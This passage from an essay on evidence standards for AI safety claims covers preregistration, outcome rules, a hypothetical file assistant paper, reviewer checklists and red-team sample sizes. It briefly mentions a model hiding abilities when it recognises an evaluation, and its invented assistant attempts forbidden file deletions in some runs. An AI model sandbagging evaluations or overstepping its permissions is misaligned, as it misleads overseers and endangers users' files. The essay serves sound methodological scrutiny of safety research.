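Another objection to preregistration is that NLP moves quickly, and someone could register an idea just to claim it, discouraging others from running the experiment. Van Miltenburg and colleagues point out that authors can keep a registration private until they finish and still use its time stamp to show they had the idea first. But a private registration can't prevent two groups from unknowingly doing the same work.

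Vaccaro quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistration "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". If anyone can check a result for a dollar, perhaps publishing the code is enough. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easier to try many versions without disclosing them, and that the published code usually reproduces only the version that worked. Other people could try different prompts, but reviewers rarely have the time.

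The hardest objection to preregistration is that researchers can register a study after looking at the data. Most NLP studies use public datasets, so researchers can find a pattern first and then "predict" it. Søgaard and colleagues observe that the obvious remedy, registering before the data exist, would allow only one registered study per dataset. The supporter of registration in their paper welcomes the pressure to create new test data.

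Disclosure is a weaker remedy, but researchers already use it. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) discloses that its authors had seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks before they registered. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) gives times to the second, which show that its authors registered their plan for one experiment 38 seconds before the first paid call to a model. The times can't show what the authors had tried before writing the plan. The authors registered some later tests after seeing related results, and they describe these tests as follow-ups, "not independent confirmations".

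Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring registration only where a false positive would have serious consequences, as in medical or legal applications. By that standard, a claim that an AI system is safe enough to release should require registration. A demonstration that a system can fail needs registration less, because one logged failure is enough, however many prompts the researchers tried first. But the number of prompts matters greatly when estimating how often the system fails.

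### Registering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers using language models can repeat an experiment until they like the answer, and then register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers experiment freely on current models, then register the complete procedure and run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Researchers outside that model's developer can't tune their prompts to it before registering, because they don't have access to it yet.

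The researchers tried this on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, had been written by AI. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, with no reason for the second day to come out lower. The researchers ran 11 configurations of prompts and settings on models from four companies and counted how often a false effect on one model disappeared on the next. It disappeared in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. In their own registered trial, it disappeared in 6 of 7 cases.

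The method seems sound, but the figures are less impressive than they look. In the food task, a configuration counted as showing a false effect if the model chose the second day at least 53% of the time. With 100 diaries, random choices would reach that threshold in 31% of attempts. Only 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration reached it, so about three quarters of follow-up runs would have missed it regardless of the previous model's result. Many of the 44 probably reached it by chance and would seldom do so again. A false effect might carry over more often if the prompt were worded to push any model toward one answer. When Thomas and colleagues simulated researchers who deliberately chose the most promising configurations, at least 60% of the false effects still disappeared.

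To check that the safeguard did not remove real effects too, the researchers also planted effects of known size in the food data. The next model detected these about as often as a second run of the same model did. The average wait for a new model was two weeks.

The approach suits questions about language models in general, or studies that use a model as a measuring instrument, but it is limited for safety claims. A developer who claims that a particular model is safe has to test that model, and its successor may behave differently.

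### A registered tautology is still a tautology

Preregistration can prevent the loss of evidence caused by selective reporting. In the earlier example, a pass picked from five tests had a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and registering a single test and reporting its result either way would bring the ratio back to 5. But registration can't make a test better at distinguishing safe systems from unsafe ones, so a pass on a test that every unsafe system passes would still have a ratio of 1.

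Row (b) of the file assistant paper is true by construction, because "unsafe" there means running without the gate. The authors could fill in Vaccaro's template, predict 500 unsafe runs against 0, follow the plan exactly and confirm the prediction, and the result would still be no evidence about the assistant. Ahmed and Abbas had frozen and hashed their faulty grading code, and registering it would have preserved the error too.

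Preregistering more of the experiment doesn't fix a criterion that every model would meet. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes one of the stricter procedures, in which a single file holds the predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and grading scripts. If the researchers later find a flaw, they leave the original file unchanged. This prevents them from quietly relaxing a criterion, but it would also lock in one that no model could fail.

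A registered report offers more protection than preregistration alone, because a reviewer reads the definition of "unsafe" before the experiment and may object to it. The time stamp does not add to that protection.

Registering a smoke check is sensible as long as nobody mistakes it for the main test. *Gubernaut* (2026), which tests a program for regulating an agent's simulated emotions, registered offline checks that had to pass before any model ran. No model had produced any output by then, so the passes were evidence only about the code. In the file assistant paper, registering "the pipeline will complete on ten of ten prompts" would show that the authors had not chosen the number ten afterwards, but it would not show what the assistant tries to delete.

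A preregistered prediction is still a projection until someone collects data to test it. Habdank could register all the predictions about Simulation Theology, and a journal could accept the plan as a registered report, without anyone learning whether the worldview improves an AI's behavior. Acceptance would mean that reviewers think the question is worth asking and the method could answer it.

### What a registration has to add

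A registration is useful for a safety claim when it specifies a result that would count against the claim and includes evidence that the experiment could produce that result. Canale's registered rule for measured exponents met the first requirement because its possible outcomes were "undetermined", "debt" and "scaling helps".

The authors might register the claim that the file assistant attempts a forbidden deletion in fewer than 3% of runs. They would plan 500 runs, count all attempts, including those the gate blocks, and decide in advance what to conclude from each possible result, using a 5% error rate on each side.

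| Runs with an attempt, out of 500 | Registered conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Supports the claim |
| 9 to 22 | Undetermined |
| 23 or more | Counts against the claim |

An assistant that makes an attempt in 1% of runs would land in the top row about 93% of the time, while one that does so in 3% of runs would land there 3.5% of the time. A result in the top row therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of about 26. If the authors counted 30 attempts, they would have to report that the claim had failed.

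The results in the table are reliable only if the attempts are counted accurately. If the people who label the logs miss half the attempts, they will find about 15 for an assistant with a true rate of 6%, and the result will be undetermined. If they miss three quarters, they will find seven or eight, and the claim will count as supported under the registered rule.

Gringras found an extreme case in a side experiment with three commercial agent frameworks. The software had left the answer options out of the prompts for the bias questions, so no model could choose "unknown", and the results looked like a dramatic increase in bias. Another error made the scoring program read the pronoun "I" as an answer letter, which inflated the gap between two frameworks to 48 points. After the repair, it was 15. Gringras found both errors by reading the prompts and answers. Rerunning the analysis with hundreds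 of different statistical choices had not revealed the scoring error.

Testing measuring code on planted cases with known answers can expose faults before the main run. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study comparing how AI models represent data internally, reports that its code passed four of six such checks. One failure was trivial, a fit of 0.9978 where the plan required 0.999. In the other, an estimate was off by up to 0.057 when the tolerance was 0.02. Knowing this helps readers judge how far to trust small differences in the results.

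The file assistant paper could test its labelers on 40 planted logs mixed with ordinary ones. In the planted logs, a script would attempt forbidden deletions by several different routes. The registration would state how many of the 40 the labelers must find, say 38. If they find only 30, the researchers should fix the labeling and test it on new planted logs before they run the assistant.

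## Labels and checks for readers and reviewers

Most people read a safety claim after the experiment is over, when it is too late to register a plan. They have the paper, perhaps some code and, if they are reviewing for a conference, a chance to question the authors. They can sort most of the numbers in a results table by asking five questions.

| Question | What to request | What the paper alone can show |
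|---|---|---|
| 1. Did anyone observe this number, and in which run? | The raw log of that run, and the counts behind any percentage | Words such as "expected" or "simulated", and percentages that the stated number of runs cannot produce |
| 2. Was the real model in the loop? | The exact model version, some complete transcripts and a list of stand-ins | Usually whether the authors used scripts or simulated users, if they disclosed them |
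| 3. Could the outcome rule have returned the opposite label? | The rule itself, as code, and an example log for each label | Often the whole answer, if the authors define their labels |
| 4. Would a broken or unsafe system have scored differently? | A control that should fail, and its score | Whether the authors report such a control |
| 5. Does the claim go beyond the conditions tested? | A list of all the tasks, attacks and settings tried, including any left out | Much of the answer, from comparing the abstract with the methods |

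Doing the checks in this order saves work. If nobody observed the number, there is no log to request, and the reader can ask instead for the proof or the reason behind the forecast. If the outcome rule allows only one label, every transcript will get that label, so reading more of them won't help.

For the first question, a percentage is much less useful than a count. In nine public reports on AI models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Readers also need to know what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses in 4 cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per response matters because users receive responses, but readers can't calculate it from the published count.

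The second question doesn't rule out stand-ins like Kumar's script, as long as the authors claim nothing about how real models behave.

Reviewers can ask the third question by having the authors describe a run that would have received the opposite label under the same experimental condition. If the authors can't, the definition probably determined the result. Reviewers who have the code and the stored records can go further and apply the Treatment-Invariance Test.

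The fourth question takes the most work to answer, because someone has to run a system that ought to fail. For a safeguard, the easiest control is often to switch it off. For a red-team campaign, the authors need its success rate against both a positive control (a model known to be dangerous) and an acceptable model. In an illustration by Kaur, the rates are 90% and 10%, so a failed campaign is 9 times as likely with an acceptable model as with a dangerous one. If the second rate is 85%, that factor falls to 1.5, and five independent failed campaigns give a combined factor of only 7.6. The positive control can also make the test look more sensitive than it is, since a model that recognizes an evaluation may hide abilities that the control model showed openly.

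### What a red-team result entitles its authors to claim

Kaur answers the fifth question in detail for red-teaming, giving three conditions for extending a test result to a model in use. The test must include enough trials to distinguish a safer model from a less safe one. The test prompts must represent what the model will encounter after release. Good behavior must also carry over to other wordings and new kinds of attack, because a model may have learned only to refuse certain phrases.

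For the first condition, Kaur calculates how many prompts a test needs if the model gives no harmful answers. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other.

| Claim after a run with no harmful answers | Prompts needed if the higher rate is 1% | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odds on the lower rate have doubled | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with the higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
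| The odds on the lower rate have risen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds on the lower rate have risen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The largest of the eight public test sets in Kaur's paper has 2,100 prompts. That is enough for every claim in the 1% column, only the first in the 0.1% column, and none in the last column. Even 100,000 prompts could not double the odds if the higher rate were below about 1 in 72,000. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks developers should stop enlarging benchmarks and find other evidence.

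The strength of evidence needed depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. By Kaur's rule, the regulator needs the hundredfold increase in odds.

Kaur describes such increases as movement "toward safety", which is easy to misread as meaning that the model is harmless. In the 1% column, even the safer model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 200. A clean run of 458 prompts multiplies the odds of that rate, relative to 1%, by ten.

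The table also assumes independent trials. If a benchmark has 25 prompts per template and the outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.1, its 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. If an expert sends a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the previous answer, they count together as one trial.

On the second condition, Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had a text similarity score of 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the queries, so the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could be used to check.

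Kaur proposes a reporting form with 22 fields, including the trial unit, both counts, the result of the positive control and the strongest claim the design supports. Kaur says laboratories already have all the data needed to complete it. This seems optimistic, because one field is the rate at which the procedure finds harm in an acceptable model, which Kaur concedes elsewhere is hard to estimate.

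### Labels for the invented example

The questions lead to a label for each row of the file assistant paper. The table adds a fifth row with a behavioral measurement.

| Row | Result | Label | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Forbidden deletions executed | 0 of 500 | Proved under stated premises | The gate stops forbidden deletions if the premises hold |
| (b) Runs labeled "unsafe", meaning without the gate | 500 of 500 without the gate, 0 of 500 with it | Fixed by definition | Only the number of runs in each condition |
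| (c) Pipeline completed on sample prompts | 10 of 10 | Implementation check | The software runs from start to finish on these prompts |
| (d) Expected fall in harmful requests | 60% | Projected | Nothing about the assistant until someone measures it |
| (e) Runs with an attempted forbidden deletion, labeled from logs by people who did not know the condition | 30 of 500 without the gate, 30 of 500 with it | Measured behavior | The assistant makes such attempts in about 6% of runs on these tasks |

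Row (d) fails at the first question because nobody observed the 60%. Row (b) fails at the third. Row (c) passes the first three questions and fails at the fourth, because a crash would have changed the score but an unsafe assistant would not have.

Row (a) is the hardest to label. Somebody observed the zero, the real model was running, and the rule would have recorded a deletion if one had happened. A broken gate could have produced a different score, but with a working gate, even a reckless assistant would have scored zero. The row therefore supports a claim about the gate, not the assistant. The label "proved" fits only if the authors state the premises and give the proof. If they only installed a gate and counted 500 clean runs, they have an implementation check.

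Suppose the paper's headline claim was "Our assistant manages files safely." The first four rows support this much:

> If every deletion passes through the permission gate, the gate works as specified, and its information is correct, the assistant cannot delete files outside the permitted folder. No such deletion occurred in 500 runs. We have not measured how often the assistant attempts one.

Row (b) adds nothing to this claim, and row (d) belongs in the section on planned experiments. With row (e), the authors can replace the last sentence:

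> On our test tasks, the assistant attempted such a deletion in 30 of 500 runs with the gate (6%, 95% interval 4.2% to 8.4%) and in 30 of 500 without it.

Users now learn that there is something for the gate to stop in about one run in 17. The equal counts don't prove that the gate has no effect on attempts, since the true difference could be nearly 3 percentage points either way. A reviewer should still ask all five questions about row (e), starting with how many planted attempts the labelers found.

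The label should stand next to the number, where it is harder to lose. In *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a correct label gets separated from its number. The paper studies whether models that refuse harmful requests still have dangerous concepts accessible internally, and it had people check a sample of an AI judge's decisions about which concepts were relevant. All 800 annotation records matched their source entries. The text explains that this "checks record integrity" and that two other figures, 94% agreement between annotators and 107 of 110 hazard terms confirmed, assess the annotations themselves. But a bar chart shows all three percentages side by side under the heading "Human judgments confirm candidate relevance". Someone who looks only at the chart could take the perfect score for the best evidence of relevance, when it is an implementation check.

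### What the conferences require

NeurIPS requires every paper submitted in 2026 to include a checklist of 16 questions, and rejects papers without one before review. None of the questions asks authors to mark results that nobody measured. Four come close:

- Claims in the abstract and introduction should match the theoretical and experimental results. Authors may mention goals they haven't reached if they make that clear.
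- Authors should give the full assumptions and a complete proof for every theorem.
- Authors should explain what kind of variation their error bars capture. For a simulation, this could reveal that the bars show only differences between sets of random numbers.
- Authors should disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs.

The file assistant paper could answer all four questions honestly without changing the table, because row (b) comes with its definition and row (d) includes the word "expected". Answering "No" is also generally not a reason for rejection if the answer is justified.

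The NeurIPS (2026) handbook holds authors responsible for everything in their papers and warns that AI tools can produce hallucinated plots. ICML, another leading machine learning conference, forbids fabricated data in its *Peer-review Ethics* and requires authors who discover a significant error before final publication to notify the organizers and either correct or retract the paper. Neither these rules nor ICML's 2026 author instructions require authors to label unmeasured results. The ban on fabrication covers a made-up number reported as a measurement, but not a tautological test or an honest forecast in a results table.

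One more checklist question would cover these cases: "Does every number in the results come from running the system it describes, and could that run have produced a different number? If not, where does the paper mark the exceptions?"

### Navaie's code for safety research

Keivan Navaie proposes a much broader set of rules in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The code has eight principles:

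1. Preregister studies and release code, data and models, or document what is withheld and why.
2. Report all results, including failures, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Match the strength of each claim to its quantified support.
4. Have an independent team try to break any major safety claim.
5. Keep code, data and models in permanent, versioned archives.
6. Make red-team review the default and reward people who find flaws.
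7. Keep a register of what remains uncertain.
8. Separate speculation from fact, with clear labels on conjecture.

The eighth principle comes closest to requiring the labels in the example. But in Navaie's scoring guide, which scores each principle 0 if absent, 1 if partial and 2 if met, it becomes "decision relevance". A paper meets it by stating the limits of its claims, disclosing conflicts of interest and explaining how decision-makers should use the result. The guide has no criterion for labeling conjecture, so a paper could score 16 out of 16 even with an unlabeled forecast in its results table.

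Navaie tried the guide on eight influential papers, including the GPT-4 technical report. A second person scored three of them, which gave 24 scores to compare. The two agreed on 83% of the scores, and the weighted kappa was 0.79. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The abstract reports the 0.79 but omits that it comes from three papers. Navaie presents the trial only as a sign that people can apply the guide, and leaves open whether papers with higher scores are more reliable.

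Navaie also writes that independent verification and uncertainty accounting scored near zero in every group of papers. The published table supports this for uncertainty accounting, which scored zero, but not for verification. Three of the four groups averaged between 0.75 and 1 on verification, which means they had strong internal checks but no outside ones. Full reporting, the second principle, did worse, with zeros in every group.

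As a pilot for the planned study of at least 30 alignment papers, Navaie alone checked ten for its five features.

| Feature | Papers with it, out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 59.6% to 98.2% |
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Meets the transparency criterion | 1 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
| Meets the complete-reporting criterion | 1 | 1.8% to 40.4% |
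| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0% to 27.8% |

Navaie concludes from the last row that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. But the interval still includes rates above one paper in four, and a new paper can rarely report independent verification because other teams usually replicate a result after publication. An outside audit before publication would count, so the zero is better evidence that such audits are rare than that nobody ever checks the claims. In the full study, two people will score each paper.

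### Objections

Reviewers have little time, and five questions for every number would take up more of it. NeurIPS doesn't require them to read supplementary material, and ICML lets them decide whether to read the appendices. Reviewers also miss errors that are easy to check. Ansari analyzed 100 AI-generated citations that named nonexistent sources or gave false details, all from 53 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Each paper had three to five reviewers.

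Authors can do much of the work themselves, since they know where their numbers came from and can label a table in minutes. Reviewers can then concentrate on the one or two results that the headline claim depends on. The NeurIPS review form already asks reviewers for three to five questions for the authors, who may send code if a reviewer requests it. Outcome rules should be in the main text, where reviewers will see them.

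Coding agents may take over some of the checking. *Reproducing ICML 2026* (ICML 2026 Agent Repro, 2026) describes a summer event whose organizers invited volunteers to have agents reproduce conference papers claim by claim and publish logbooks, which an automated judge then checked. Such reproductions would help most with the first question. They would not expose the problem in row (b), since a perfect reproduction would return 500 and 0 again.

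Another worry is that labels will become a formality, with authors writing "measured" beside everything, just as they can tick every box on a checklist. Navaie expects some of this and proposes random audits of published files, a lottery that selects claims for independent verification, and a public page for reporting errors. If a conference audited one paper in ten at random, an author who mislabeled numbers in ten papers would have about a 65% chance of being audited at least once. Even without audits, an author who labels a "60%" in a results table "measured" cannot later explain that it was an expectation, as they could if the number had no label.

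Confidential data is a more serious obstacle. Logs may contain customers' files or working instructions for an attack, and a company may not want to reveal its system. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full release, release with parts removed, access for approved outsiders, and delayed release. A committee with at least one independent member would sign each restriction, publicly record what kind of material is missing, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang and colleagues similarly keep harmful model outputs under controlled access and favor releasing the evaluation code, aggregate results and provenance data.

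Reviewers can answer several of the questions without the sensitive material, because the outcome rule, the counts and the score on a control seldom contain secrets. The logs are harder to check, because a reader who can't see them has to trust whoever did. If the logs are withheld, the paper should name the people who checked them and disclose any ties those people have to the developer.

Labels might also discourage early ideas. An author with a promising design and no data may fear that reviewers will stop reading at the word "projected". This fear has some basis, since NeurIPS tells reviewers to consider whether a paper is complete or still in progress. But the conference also tells them not to penalize theory papers for having no experiments, and it has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for ambitious ideas that one paper can't fully validate. That category has a high bar, and its papers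 still need strong support for their claims.

Navaie's code requires less of exploratory work. Researchers doing it have to label their conjectures, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. If experimental results are meant to guide research, they need preregistration or an analysis plan. A claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk needs independent verification or adversarial testing. Under these rules, the file assistant's designers could publish their 60% forecast as soon as they had a reason for it, but they would need much stronger evidence before telling users that the assistant is safe.
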